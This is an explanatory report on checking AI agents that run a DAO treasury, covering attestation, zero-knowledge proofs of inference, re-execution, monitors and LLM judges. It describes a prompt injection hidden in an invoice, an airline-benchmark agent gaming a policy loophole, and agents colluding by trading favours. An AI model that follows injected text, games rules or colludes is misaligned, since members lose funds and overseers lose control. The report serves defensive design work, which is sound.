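An auditor who relies on attestation doesn't have to take the operator's word, but she must trust several other parties. With Nitro, the main one is Amazon, which runs the server, measures the program and signs the result. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that Nitro has no memory encryption and so offers no protection from an Amazon insider with physical access. The post's author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain on trusted hardware.

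With Intel and AMD hardware, the auditor trusts the chip maker's signature, but she may not learn who has the machine. According to the post, an attestation from an Intel-based server at Google Cloud contains no Google signature tying it to Google's premises, so an identical program on a machine in somebody's basement could produce the same evidence.

The location matters because researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that someone with physical access to a server can undermine these protections, and the vendors regard physical attacks as out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025; AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025; SC Media, *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*). For clause C, that person could be the operator whose honesty is in question. To address this, the Shade Agents contract keeps a list of approved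 machines, each with its own identifier, and NEAR advises choosing machines in secure data centres. The treasury DAO should do the same and refuse attestations from hardware that an operator keeps on its own premises.

Using hardware from several vendors makes approvals harder to forge but confidential data easier to expose. If two enclaves from different vendors both have to approve a payment, forging an attestation from one is not enough to get it approved. But both enclaves then hold the suppliers' confidential offers, so a break in either one exposes the offers.

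NEAR also recommends putting spending limits in the smart contract, in case someone extracts an agent's key from a compromised enclave. Clauses A and B alone would not stop a thief, who could get around the weekly cap by paying many new addresses. The DAO would also need a list of permitted recipients or a cap on each agent's total spending.

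## Checking a computation by proof or by running it again

Relying on attestation means trusting a chip maker and, often, whoever has physical access to the machine. A DAO can avoid this by checking the computation directly. One way is for the operator to supply a zero-knowledge proof. This is a short proof that a stated computation is correct, and it keeps chosen inputs hidden. Another way is re-execution, in which someone else repeats the computation and compares the results.

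Reading an agent's output cannot replace checking its computation by proof or by running it again. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a routing service could secretly switch to another model to save money, and even a high-quality answer is unreliable evidence of which model wrote it.

### How a model's run becomes a proof

Suppose an agent reads an invoice and orders a payment of 9,000 tokens, and its operator wants to prove that the approved model produced the order. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the building blocks that most such proofs share. Put together, they work roughly like this:

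1. **Commit to the weights.** The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learned in training. The software turns them into a short fingerprint, of a special kind that lets the operator later prove facts about the weights without revealing them. The DAO publishes the fingerprint of the approved model once.
2. **Write the run as constraints.** Proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the software first rounds the model's fractions. Every operation then becomes an equation. If the model multiplies the inputs 4 and 5 by the weights 3 and 2 and adds the products, the constraint is *y* = 3 × 4 + 2 × 5, which only *y* = 22 satisfies.
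3. **Record the witness.** The software runs the rounded model and keeps every intermediate value. Together these values form the witness.
4. **Prove the matrix products.** A procedure called sumcheck covers the large multiplications.
5. **Prove the other functions.** Lookup tables cover the steps that are hard to write as additions and multiplications.
6. **Verify.** The verifier checks the proof against the fingerprint, the input and the output. If the input is confidential, she checks against a commitment to it.

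Sumcheck is worth following in detail because most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and each entry of the result is a sum of products. Take a sum with only four terms, 3, 5, 2 and 7, and a claimed total of 17. Label the terms with two binary digits, *a* and *b*. This formula gives all four terms when *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, but it also has a value for any other numbers:

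*g*(*a*, *b*) = 3 − *a* + 2*b* + 3*ab*

The prover and the verifier then have this exchange:

- The prover adds up the terms over *b* and sends *p*(*a*) = 8 + *a*. The verifier checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 8 + 9 = 17.
- The verifier picks a random value for *a*, say 4, and calculates *p*(4) = 12.
- The prover sends *q*(*b*) = *g*(4, *b*) = −1 + 14*b*. The verifier checks that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = −1 + 13 = 12.
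- The verifier picks a random value for *b*, say 10, and calculates *q*(10) = 139. The prover then has to open the commitment to the original numbers and show that *g*(4, 10) really is 139.

A prover who claimed a total of 20 would have to send a false formula, such as 9 + 2*a*. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a random choice of *a* almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim, in this case 17 instead of 12. The false claims continue from round to round until a check against the commitment exposes them.

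Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of a billion terms takes about thirty rounds. For a matrix product, the prover sends quadratic formulas instead of lines, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. A false claim about 2ⁿ terms therefore passes the check with probability at most 2*n*/*p*, where *p* is the prime. For thirty rounds and a 256-bit prime, this probability is less than 1 in 10⁷⁵.

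Softmax turns a model's scores into probabilities using exponentials, which take many constraints to express. Using a lookup table is simpler. The software commits in advance to a table of valid inputs and outputs, then proves that every pair the model used appears in the table.

A treasury contract cannot exchange messages with every operator, so practical systems usually replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far. Clause C also requires a proof for the guardrail. The two proofs must refer to the same payment order, or an operator could prove that the model wrote one order and that the guardrail approved another.

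### Why proving takes so long

Xia, Xu and Wang found that proving the computation of one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a system called zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running the layer normally.

Part of the reason is that AI chips are fast at multiplying 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, and each multiplication of that size requires many smaller ones. Another reason is that a proof has to account for every intermediate value in the witness, whereas an ordinary run can discard most of these values after using them. DeepProve, a prover for small language models, needed 60 GB of the server's memory for a 64-token input and 260 GB for a 1,024-token input, although the model had only 270 million parameters.

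The prover must also commit to this data. With one hash-based scheme, committing to a list of 268 million numbers and proving a single fact about it took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor.

There is no obvious step to speed up. With zkLLM, opening the commitments took the most time at 1,024 tokens, but generating the witness took the most at 2,048. Xia, Xu and Wang made four engineering changes to zkLLM, but proving time fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds because some changes slowed proving about as much as others sped it up.

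DeepProve's setup, which includes the commitment to the weights, took 295 to 460 seconds. An operator would have to repeat it only after the DAO approved a new model.

### One decision of 500 tokens

Suppose the agent writes 500 tokens to compare two offers and draft a payment order. The table combines published figures collected by Xia, Xu and Wang with one of their own measurements. The last column scales each figure to 500 tokens.

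| System | Model | Hardware | Cost | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 803 s for one pass over 2,048 tokens | 4.6 days |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 174 tokens per minute | 2.9 minutes |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 86 tokens per minute | 5.8 minutes |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | CPU server | 0.30 s per token | 2.5 minutes |
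| DeepProve, measured by Xia, Xu and Wang | Gemma 3, 270 million | One A100 GPU | 1,319 s for 512 tokens | 21 minutes |

The 4.6-day estimate is for proving every pass of the model separately with zkLLM, which proves a single pass over a prompt. A model makes a new pass for each token it writes, so a 500-token text would need 500 proofs. The estimate assumes that each proof takes as long as one for a full 2,048-token pass, which is too pessimistic for a short text. DeepProve and zkAgent avoid the repetition by proving the whole finished text at once.

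The two Gemma 3 rows aren't directly comparable, because the faster rate is for ordinary processors (CPUs) and Xia, Xu and Wang ran DeepProve's GPU version. When they repeated one of the published CPU tests, they got 57.1 tokens per minute, close to the published 64. That rate leaves out the time DeepProve spends running the rounded model to generate the witness. At 57.1 tokens per minute, 512 tokens should take about nine minutes, but the complete process took 27.

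The proof from the 1,319-second run was 18 MB, and checking it took 3.9 seconds. But these models are very small, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019, is unsuitable for running a treasury.

Research software may also prove less than it appears to. Xia, Xu and Wang found that the proof in the refactored public version of zkLLM did not depend on the values of the weights. The proof would still verify if someone altered the weights, so it could not serve as evidence for clause C.

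### Two claims of proofs in seconds

The fastest entry by far in the survey by Xia, Xu and Wang is 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, on one H100 GPU. They mark this figure as coming from a vendor's blog post without peer review. The vendor, Attestable, is an Israeli startup founded in 2025. CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI* reports Attestable's first funding round.

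noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an analysis by a consultancy, traces the figure to a test on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens. Attestable called its measurements "alpha results". It did not name its proof system or publish the total proving time or the memory required, and by 12 August it had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat the test. The figure is best treated as a company's claim.

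At 53 tokens per second, a 500-token decision would take 9.4 seconds to prove, assuming the prover is as fast on short texts as on long ones, which is doubtful. When Xia, Xu and Wang tested a prover for fine-tuning (additional training of an existing model), opening the commitments to a 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048. If Attestable's system has a similar fixed delay, it will prove short decisions more slowly than 53 tokens per second.

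In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which the survey does not cover. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 110 tokens per second for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, also on one H100. At that rate, the 500-token decision would take about 4.5 seconds, with the same caveat about short texts. The achievement is somewhat smaller than the model's size suggests, because Maverick uses only about 17 billion parameters per token.

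If either claim is correct, the treasury could require a proof for every payment and wait only seconds for it. Attestable's proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, which is a lot to put on a blockchain for each invoice, but validators could check them off-chain in less than a second and report the result.

Fast proofs would help most with models whose owners keep the weights secret. A company could publish a fingerprint of its weights and prove that each answer came from them without revealing them. The DAO would still have to find out which model the fingerprint identifies. Xia, Xu and Wang describe an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider keeps the advertised architecture and number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof is still valid because the provider did run those weights. A DAO avoids this problem if it calculates the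 fingerprint itself from a public model it has tested. For a secret model, it needs evidence that the fingerprint belongs to the weights that an auditor tested.

### Proving one fact about a payment

Many rules don't depend on how a model reached its decision. Clause A, for example, concerns only the amount, and proving that a hidden amount is below 10,000 takes much less computation than proving that the model that chose it was run correctly. This kind of proof is called a predicate proof. A predicate is a statement that is either true or false of a given value.

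Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, built a gateway through which agents exchange such proofs instead of the underlying data. The agent commits to an amount *v* by publishing

*C* = *vG* + *rH*

where *r* is a random number, and *G* and *H* are fixed points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. The commitment hides *v*, and the agent can't later claim a different amount. For a limit of 10,000, the verifier calculates 10,000*G* − *C*, which is a commitment to 10,000 − *v*. The agent then proves that both *v* and 10,000 − *v* lie between 0 and 2³² − 1.

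For a payment of 9,000, the difference is 1,000 and the proof works. For a payment of 12,000, the difference is −2,000, which becomes a very large positive number in modular arithmetic. That number is far outside the permitted range, so the agent cannot produce a valid proof.

On a single virtual processor, a proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 millisecond to check, and it occupied 608 bytes. The system rejected altered proofs, proofs reused for a different order and all 2,000 attempts to forge part of a proof. Gopalakrishna treats the forgery test as a check on the software, because the security depends on established cryptography.

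The treasury's payments are already public, so clause A needs no proof. Predicate proofs would become useful if the agents also paid from private accounts. They could also cover the weekly cap, because adding two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the amounts. A verifier could add the commitments for one supplier's payments over seven days and ask for a proof that the total is at most 50,000. The agent would have to supply a commitment for every payment, so the problem of incomplete records would return.

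If the token has eighteen decimal places, the limit in clause A takes 74 bits when counted in its smallest unit, but Gopalakrishna measured proofs only up to 64 bits. Counting in thousandths of a token would bring both limits within 32 bits.

Aegis, an earlier protocol, was designed to prove that an agent's private data complies with a policy. According to Gopalakrishna, its evaluation was a simulation that drew proving times from a statistical distribution instead of measuring them. Those times are therefore assumptions about Aegis's speed.

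### A true proof about false data

The most important limitation Gopalakrishna reports is that a proof can be valid for a committed value that does not match the real records. An agent could pay 12,000 tokens from a private account, commit to 9,000 and correctly prove that 9,000 is below the limit, even though the actual payment was not.

It helps if the source of the data makes the commitment. If a payment service signed a commitment to the amount it had transferred, the agent could not substitute another number. The verifier would then depend on the payment service, much as smart contracts depend on oracles.

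Gopalakrishna's other remedy combines the proof with an attestation from trusted hardware. The attestation includes a hash of the commitment, and the proof includes a hash of the attestation, so nobody can swap out either one. A verifier would learn that the amount was below the limit and that a particular program had read it. Gopalakrishna tested this only with a mock attestation service whose root secret anyone could derive. The test shows that the steps work together but provides no evidence that the scheme is secure.

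Even on real hardware, the program would get its data through a server that the operator may control, so it would need its own encrypted connection to the source. The server could then delay the data but not change it.

The timing of predicate proofs also reveals information. An observer who cannot see any amounts might still notice that an agent requested forty limit checks on Friday afternoon. And some conditions cannot be stated as arithmetic. Gopalakrishna's example is whether a message is appropriate for a client, and favouritism under clause D would be just as hard to state that way.

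### Why two honest runs can disagree

In re-execution, a validator runs the approved model with the agent's input and settings and compares the output with the operator's. This needs no new mathematics, but each check takes about as much computation as the original run. The validator also sees the input, including any confidential offers, unless the check takes place inside trusted hardware.

Checking a computation by running it again is difficult because the results can differ even when nobody has cheated. Computers store fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. On a machine that kept only four digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 1,000, because each 0.4 would be rounded away, but 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 1,001.

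A GPU divides a long sum among many small processing units and combines their results. How it does so can vary with the type of chip, the software version and the number of other requests it is handling. The resulting differences in the sum are usually tiny, but a language model picks each word by comparing scores. If "approve" and "refuse" score almost the same, a difference in the seventh decimal place can change the choice, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that choice.

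Many models also choose words partly at random, so the validator needs the operator's random seed, the number that determines those choices. Even with the same seed, a validator that requires an exact match could penalise an operator for having a different graphics card.

### Making every run identical

One solution is to remove the differences. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) describe a system that their company, Eigen Labs, built to do this. Every request specifies the model, the software package, the driver version, the type of GPU and the random seed. Custom code makes the GPU add numbers in a fixed order.

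The researchers ran 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines, 10,000 runs in total, and recorded a hash of the prompt, scores and tokens each time. All the hashes for a given prompt matched. The results also stayed the same when they changed the number of requests processed together by 20% or gave the GPUs other work. The fixed order made the model only about 1.8% slower.

When Alves and colleagues compared an A100 with an H100, none of the outputs matched, although the scores differed by only about one part in ten million. The treasury DAO would therefore have to require all its operators and validators to use the same type of GPU. If an agent uses tools, the validator also needs a saved copy of what the agent saw, because a supplier's website, for example, may have changed by the time the validator repeats the run. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed logs of outside calls.

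Faulty hardware can also look like fraud. During testing, a defective memory module made results differ until the team switched on error correction. In a live network, the machine's operator might have lost a deposit without cheating.

EigenAI repeats a run only if someone asks. The operator publishes the encrypted request and output with a signed receipt, and the result remains provisional for a fixed period. During that time, anyone can file a formal challenge or ask a few validators for an informal check. A formal challenge goes to a committee whose members are chosen in proportion to their deposits. Each member repeats the run inside trusted hardware and votes on whether the output is identical. The hardware receives the decryption key only after proving which program it is running.

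Under the voting rule, the operator loses money unless at least two-thirds of the votes confirm the output. With a hundred equal votes, 34 dishonest members could therefore punish an honest operator, even if the other 66 had reproduced the output exactly. Alves and colleagues assume that honest validators hold at least two-thirds of the deposits, so their design has almost no margin for error in that assumption.

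### Allowing for small differences

A network whose operators own different GPUs can accept results that are close enough. It then has to decide how close. Standard numerical analysis gives a worst case for the rounding error in a sum of *n* terms:

error ≤ about (*n* − 1) × *u* × (the sum of the terms' sizes)

Here *u* is the largest relative error from a single rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for ordinary 32-bit numbers. For 4,096 terms, the limit is about 0.00025 times the sum of the terms' sizes. Real errors are normally much smaller, because many rounding errors cancel out. A network that accepted any error up to this limit would never accuse an honest operator of a bad sum, but a dishonest operator could hide small changes within it. Limits based on measured errors would leave less room for this, at the risk of an occasional false accusation.

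Small errors also build up over a long computation, so comparing only the final outputs isn't very informative. TAO, a protocol for models that use this kind of arithmetic, combines tolerances with a step-by-step dispute. To see how such a dispute works in general, suppose the operator and a challenger disagree about a run with 1,000 operations. Both commit to their intermediate results and compare them after operation 500. If those agree within the tolerance, the fault must lie in the second half, and otherwise in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until, after ten rounds, only one operation remains, which validators can recompute without running the whole model.

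This means the network doesn't have to require identical hardware, and the computationally heavy part occurs only in a dispute. However, someone still has to repeat the run to notice a problem, and both parties have to keep their intermediate results until the challenge period ends.

### Comparing with a reference run

DiFR replaces the exact comparison with a statistical one, based on how far an output diverges from a trusted reference run. A checker could do this for the treasury by feeding the operator's finished text into a copy of the approved model. At each position, the checker compares the operator's token with the one the copy would have chosen using the same random seed. The copy always continues from the operator's own text, so one harmless early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

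Suppose, using invented rates, that harmless rounding changes one token in 200 and a cheaper model changes one in 20. A 500-token decision would then contain an average of 2.5 mismatches if the operator was honest and 25 if the operator used the cheaper model. If mismatches are independent and the checker flags any run with ten or more, she will wrongly flag about one honest run in 3,800 and miss about one dishonest run in 5,900.

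Counting mismatches reveals a swapped model but might miss a single altered token. An operator could run the approved model and then change the recipient's name in the payment order, which would add only one mismatch. The checker should therefore also look at how unlikely each mismatched token is under the reference model. Rounding errors change choices that were nearly tied, whereas the reference model would give the false name a probability close to zero.

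Checking a finished text is quicker than writing one, because the model can process all the tokens in one pass. But the checker needs the approved model and the operator's full input. If the model's owner keeps the weights secret, only the owner could run the check.

### Sharing the work among a committee

Validators can reduce the computation further by checking only parts of a run. The operator builds a Merkle tree from the model's intermediate results and publishes the root. A committee then picks random positions, asks for the results there and recomputes them. The committee must pick the positions after the operator publishes the root, or the operator could prepare correct results for just those positions.

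If a fraction *f* of the positions is wrong and the committee checks *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

Thirty random checks find an error 96% of the time if 10% of the positions are wrong, but only 0.3% of the time if one position in 10,000 is wrong. Sampling is good at detecting a substituted model, which changes nearly every position, but poor at detecting a single deliberate change. The committee should always check the positions that produced the amount and the recipient, and choose the rest at random.

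A committee member can also save effort by copying a colleague's verdict. To prevent this, members could first publish commitments to their answers and reveal the answers only after everyone has committed. Members controlled by the same operator could still share one answer privately, so the DAO has to choose the committee in a way that prevents Sybil identities from dominating it.

### How the methods compare

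| Method | What it shows | Cost | Delay | Privacy | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Which program the hardware loaded | Responses 25–38% slower in one set of tests, plus a larger server | About 0.1 s | Inputs can stay hidden | The chip maker or cloud company, and anyone with physical access |
| Proof of a model's whole run | The committed model produced this output from this input | Hundreds of times the ordinary computation in Xia, Xu and Wang's tests | Minutes for very small models; seconds for large ones, if recent claims hold | Weights and inputs can stay hidden | The proof software, and whoever vouches for the weights |
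| Predicate proof | A committed value meets a condition | 6.2 ms of computing | Milliseconds | The value stays hidden | The source of the value |
| Exact re-execution (EigenAI) | The same output results on the same type of GPU | 1.8% per run, plus a full run for each check | Until the period for challenges ends | Validators decrypt the data only inside trusted hardware | Two-thirds of the deposits, and the trusted hardware |
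| Tolerances with a dispute (TAO) | No disputed operation exceeded its tolerance | A full run by any challenger | Until the period for challenges ends | The challenger sees the input | At least one active, honest challenger, and whoever sets the tolerances |
| Reference run (DiFR) | The output is statistically consistent with the approved model | One pass over the finished text | The time for that pass | The checker sees the input | The checker and the reference copy |
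| Sampling by a committee | The sampled parts of the run are correct | A fraction of a run | Until the committee responds | Members see the parts they check | Enough honest members, and a fair random choice |

A challenge period would be awkward for most treasury payments because the DAO cannot recover money it has sent. It could hold large payments until the period ends and send small ones immediately, accepting some risk on each.

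All of these methods can confirm a run that ends in a forbidden payment. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to choose that supplier regardless of price. The approved model follows the text, the approved guardrail fails to detect it, and the agent pays 9,000 tokens for something a rival offered for 7,000. The proof of the run is still valid, and a validator who repeats the run gets the same order.

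## Behaviour that is hard to specify

Clause D says that agents must not favour their operators over the members. A proof that the approved model produced a payment order does little to show that an agent complied with this clause. "Favour" is vague, and agents will meet situations that the members never considered. An agent's reasons can't be seen from its payments, and several agents can together cause a harm that none of them causes alone.

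### Vague words and unforeseen cases

Members who voted for clause D may have meant different things by it. Some might want to ban every purchase from a firm in which the operator has a stake, while others might accept such purchases at a fair price. The first group would call the purchase of the 9,000-token report a breach as soon as they learned of the operator's stake, while the second would ask whether the report was worth 2,000 tokens more than the rival's.

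A policy can be vague even when it contains a number. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) describes a test of software that audits agents' records against written policies. The test left out two policies because they were ambiguous, and a limit of "over $100" required a decision about which amounts to add up.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 such gaps in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. The airline policy forbids changes to basic-economy flights but doesn't mention cancelling the booking and making a new one. It also lets customers upgrade their cabin, and lets customers in higher cabins change flights, without stating whether someone may upgrade and then change flights.

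Cao had three models attempt every task four times. They succeeded in 37% of attempts at the seven airline tasks with a relevant policy gap and 51% of attempts at the rest. GPT-5 had the best score on the unaffected tasks (64.5%) and the worst on the affected ones (32.1%). Cao concludes that the scores partly reflect whether a model happened to read the policy as the annotator did. However, seven tasks are a small sample, and Cao decided which readings were defensible. The benchmark's maintainers later revised all seven tasks but left the policy unchanged. They prescribed opposite answers for two tasks that both depend on upgrading and then changing a flight.

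An agent can also get around a rule in a way that its writers never thought of. *Soteria* (2026) gives an example from the same airline tasks. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation, so the agent upgraded it to business class, which did qualify, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave full credit because cancellation was the expected outcome. A treasury agent could do something similar if the members required three offers for any purchase from a connected firm. It could collect two offers from companies that had no interest in the job, so that the record showed the required three.

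Code can check compliance only with the programmer's reading of the rule. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports a gate that let through no forbidden changes in 100 airline conversations. The gate's rules allow an upgrade followed by a flight change, which is one of the readings Cao considers open.

### Reasons that leave no trace

Suppose two agents each buy the same report from the same firm for 9,000 tokens. The blockchain shows two identical payments, even though one agent chose the firm after comparing samples and the other had an instruction to prefer its operator's company.

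Many rules cannot be checked from the action alone. *PolicyGuard* (2026) divides τ²-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 29 of them depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A complete log would contain both, but it may contain no evidence of the agent's motive, and the agent could have made up its own explanation afterwards.

Some researchers examine a model's internal state instead. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tries to distinguish agents that knew an action was forbidden from those that did not. Its data include 894 changes that commercial models made in published airline conversations, 227 of them forbidden. The researchers had a second model read each conversation up to the change and examined that model's internal state. This probably reveals more about what a reader could have known than about what the original agent knew. In a separate test on an open agent,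 they found no usable signal before its violations, which is consistent with the agent not knowing the rule.

Even someone with a clear view of the agent's reasoning could miss the operator's influence. An operator might give its agent a search tool that lists only the operator's firm and two expensive competitors. The agent would then honestly choose the best offer it could see.

### Six agents and one recipient

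Suppose the DAO gives six operators a wallet each, and every wallet enforces clauses A and B separately. On Monday, all six agents pay 9,000 tokens to the same supplier.

| | Largest payment | Supplier's weekly total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each wallet sees it | 9,000 | 9,000 | Within both limits |
| Across the treasury | 9,000 | 54,000 | 4,000 over the weekly cap |

A shared running total would prevent this, just as it stops one agent from splitting a large payment. But it would not help if operators traded favours. Operator A's agent might buy from B's firm, B's agent from C's and C's agent from A's. No agent favours its own operator, so clause D arguably doesn't cover the arrangement, although all three operators profit at the members' expense.

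To find such a ring, an investigator needs records from all three agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging agents' messages to one another, their bids and prices, and anything they read from or write to shared memory. In the treasury, a dozen operators would hold those logs, and the operators whose agents were in the ring would have the least reason to cooperate.

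AgentCity looks for coordination among its agents by comparing their full rankings of the proposals. It flags pairs whose rankings are too similar, and delays a proposal if a flagged group holds a critical share of the votes. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that a coalition can stay below the threshold. The comparison could also flag agents that haven't coordinated, because two agents that use the same model may rank proposals alike.

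### What a monitor can enforce

Some of these difficulties would remain however good the software became. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches one execution of a program, step by step, and can only stop the program.

A safety property forbids some bad event. An execution that breaks the rule does so at a definite point, and nothing later can repair the breach. Clause A is a safety property because a payment of 12,000 tokens breaks it whatever the agent does next. A monitor can therefore block that payment just before the agent makes it.

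A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as "the treasury eventually pays every approved invoice". Even if an invoice has gone unpaid for a year, the treasury could still pay it tomorrow, so no finite record can prove a breach. If the members set a deadline of 14 days, a monitor could detect a late payment, but it could not prevent one by stopping the agent, because the breach consists of doing nothing. *Run-Time Enforcement of Nonsafety Policies* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2009) showed that monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some further rules. For example, a contract could automatically pay overdue invoices.

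Whether a monitor can detect a breach also depends on what it counts as one execution. The weekly cap is an ordinary safety property for a monitor that watches the whole treasury, but six monitors that each watch one wallet will all miss the breach in the table above.

Favouritism is harder because it concerns the relation between executions. Michael Clarkson and Schneider called rules of this kind hyperproperties in a 2010 paper of that name. Suppose the same agent chooses between two firms, North and South, in two runs:

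| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| North's offer | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| South's offer | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Owner of North | The agent's operator | An unrelated company |
| Agent's choice | North | South |

Neither run proves anything alone. North's report might be better, which would justify the first choice, and South's is cheaper, which would justify the second. But if everything except the ownership is identical, the two runs together show that ownership changed the decision. The rule that they break is:

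for all runs *π* and *π′*: offers(*π*) = offers(*π′*) → choice(*π*) = choice(*π′*)

Here "offers" includes everything the agent saw except who owns the firms. Language models' choices are often partly random, so a real test would repeat each version perhaps a hundred times and compare how often the agent chose North.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies this theory to AI agents. It classes the agents' guardrails as monitors of single executions and concludes that they cannot detect a purpose that shows only when executions are compared. None of the recent defences it reviews compares separate executions that share a purpose. Monitors that do compare executions exist for other software, and *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) cites examples going back to 2016.

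Real purchases rarely come in matched pairs, so validators would have to create the second run by repeating a purchase with the ownership changed. They would need the agent's actual instructions and every offer it saw. The test can also miss a bias towards a named firm. If the operator tells the agent to "prefer North", it will choose North in both runs, so the validators should swap the firms' names as well.

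### Rules and standards

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) compares the objective that people give an AI system to an incomplete contract. People leave gaps in contracts because they cannot foresee every situation, describing each one is expensive, and a court may be unable to verify something that matters. Clause D has all three problems. The members did not foresee operators trading favours, a full list of forbidden conduct would run to many pages, and nobody may be able to prove that an agent gave a rival's offer too little attention.

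Law and custom fill many of the gaps in the instructions people give each other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot may knock the vase over because its objective doesn't cover vases. A human worker would walk around it, since any employer would expect that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way to draw on these shared expectations.

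The members can also choose how much to decide in advance. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes a rule, which settles what is allowed before anyone acts, from a standard, which leaves this to whoever judges the act later. A rule takes more work to write and a standard takes more work to apply, so rules such as the payment limits suit conduct that happens often and in much the same way. Favouritism takes many forms, which is an argument for a standard.

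If the members replaced clause D with a rule against buying from any firm in which the operator owns more than 5%, software with a reliable register of owners could apply the rule instantly. But the rule would block a bargain from a firm in which the operator owned 6% and allow an overpriced purchase from the operator's brother. Clause D's broad wording covers both cases sensibly, but it leaves operators unsure what a panel will accept.

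Combining a rule with a standard would probably work better than using either alone. The rule could require human approval for every purchase from a connected firm, and clause D could remain as the standard for cases the rule doesn't cover.

### A trader who used the code as designed

The case of Mango Markets suggests that the broad clause is worth keeping even if no program can check it. Mango was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain, governed by a DAO. In October 2022, a trader, Avraham Eisenberg, used two accounts he controlled to take both sides of a large bet on Mango's own token. He then bought enough of the token elsewhere to push its price up more than tenfold. This gave one of his accounts a paper profit, which Mango's contracts accepted as security for loans. He withdrew more than $110 million, most of which belonged to other users.

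Eisenberg said publicly that his team's actions were legal and had used "the protocol as designed". The contracts had worked as written. The members voted for a settlement in which he returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, and they agreed not to pursue a criminal investigation. A company acting for Mango later sued him for the rest, claiming that the members had accepted the settlement under duress.

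The settlement did not bind prosecutors. In April 2024, a jury in New York convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025, the trial judge overturned all three convictions. On the two commodities charges, he found that prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, so he did not rule that the manipulation was lawful. On wire fraud, he acquitted Eisenberg because prosecutors had not proved that he made a false statement to Mango. The platform was open to anyone, ran automatically and had no terms that forbade what he did.

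The treasury's members could avoid that gap by having every operator sign clause D before its agent gets access to funds. An operator that secretly favoured its own firm would then have broken a written promise, even if the contract's code allowed it.

### Language models as judges

The DAO could ask a language model to read the log of each purchase and decide whether it broke clause D. Early results on a related task were mediocre. *CHANCERY* (Irwin, Kaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if an action by a company's executives, board or shareholders was consistent with its charter, using 502 yes-or-no questions based on 79 real charters. GPT-4o answered 75.2% correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64.5% and DeepSeek-R1 58.6%. An agent that could write and run code reached 78.1%.

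Those scores depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o's score fell to 29.1% when the prompt didn't tell it to answer only "yes" or "no". Guessing should give about 50%, so the scoring probably failed to recognise many of its answers. GPT-4o also helped write the questions. Eigen Labs' *Verifiable AI for Crypto Governance* suggests using AI to check proposals against a DAO's founding documents, but concludes from CHANCERY that decisions still need human input. Eigen Labs sells services for verifying such AI.

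The CHANCERY scores are now mainly of historical interest. There appear to be no CHANCERY results for newer models, and *PLawBench* (2026) ranks GPT-4o last among the frontier models it tested on legal work, well behind the GPT-5 series.

A more recent test, *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows the improvement. It used 318 simulated customer-service conversations with planted violations, chosen because an automated judge had missed them. Depending on the industry, GPT-4o detected 51% to 57% of the violations, GPT-5 78% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro 91% to 95%. Judges were much worse at naming the correct rule and verdict at every turn of a conversation, where the best result was 57%. GPT-5's most common mistake was to apply the wrong rule, often because two rules had similar wording.

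A judge may also apply the wrong version of a rule. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) tests models on cases from before and after changes in the law. All nine models in the main comparison scored above 70% on cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old one. The newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 models still did worse on the old-law cases. The DAO should therefore give a judge only the version in force at the time of the payment.

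### Four ways to score the same conversations

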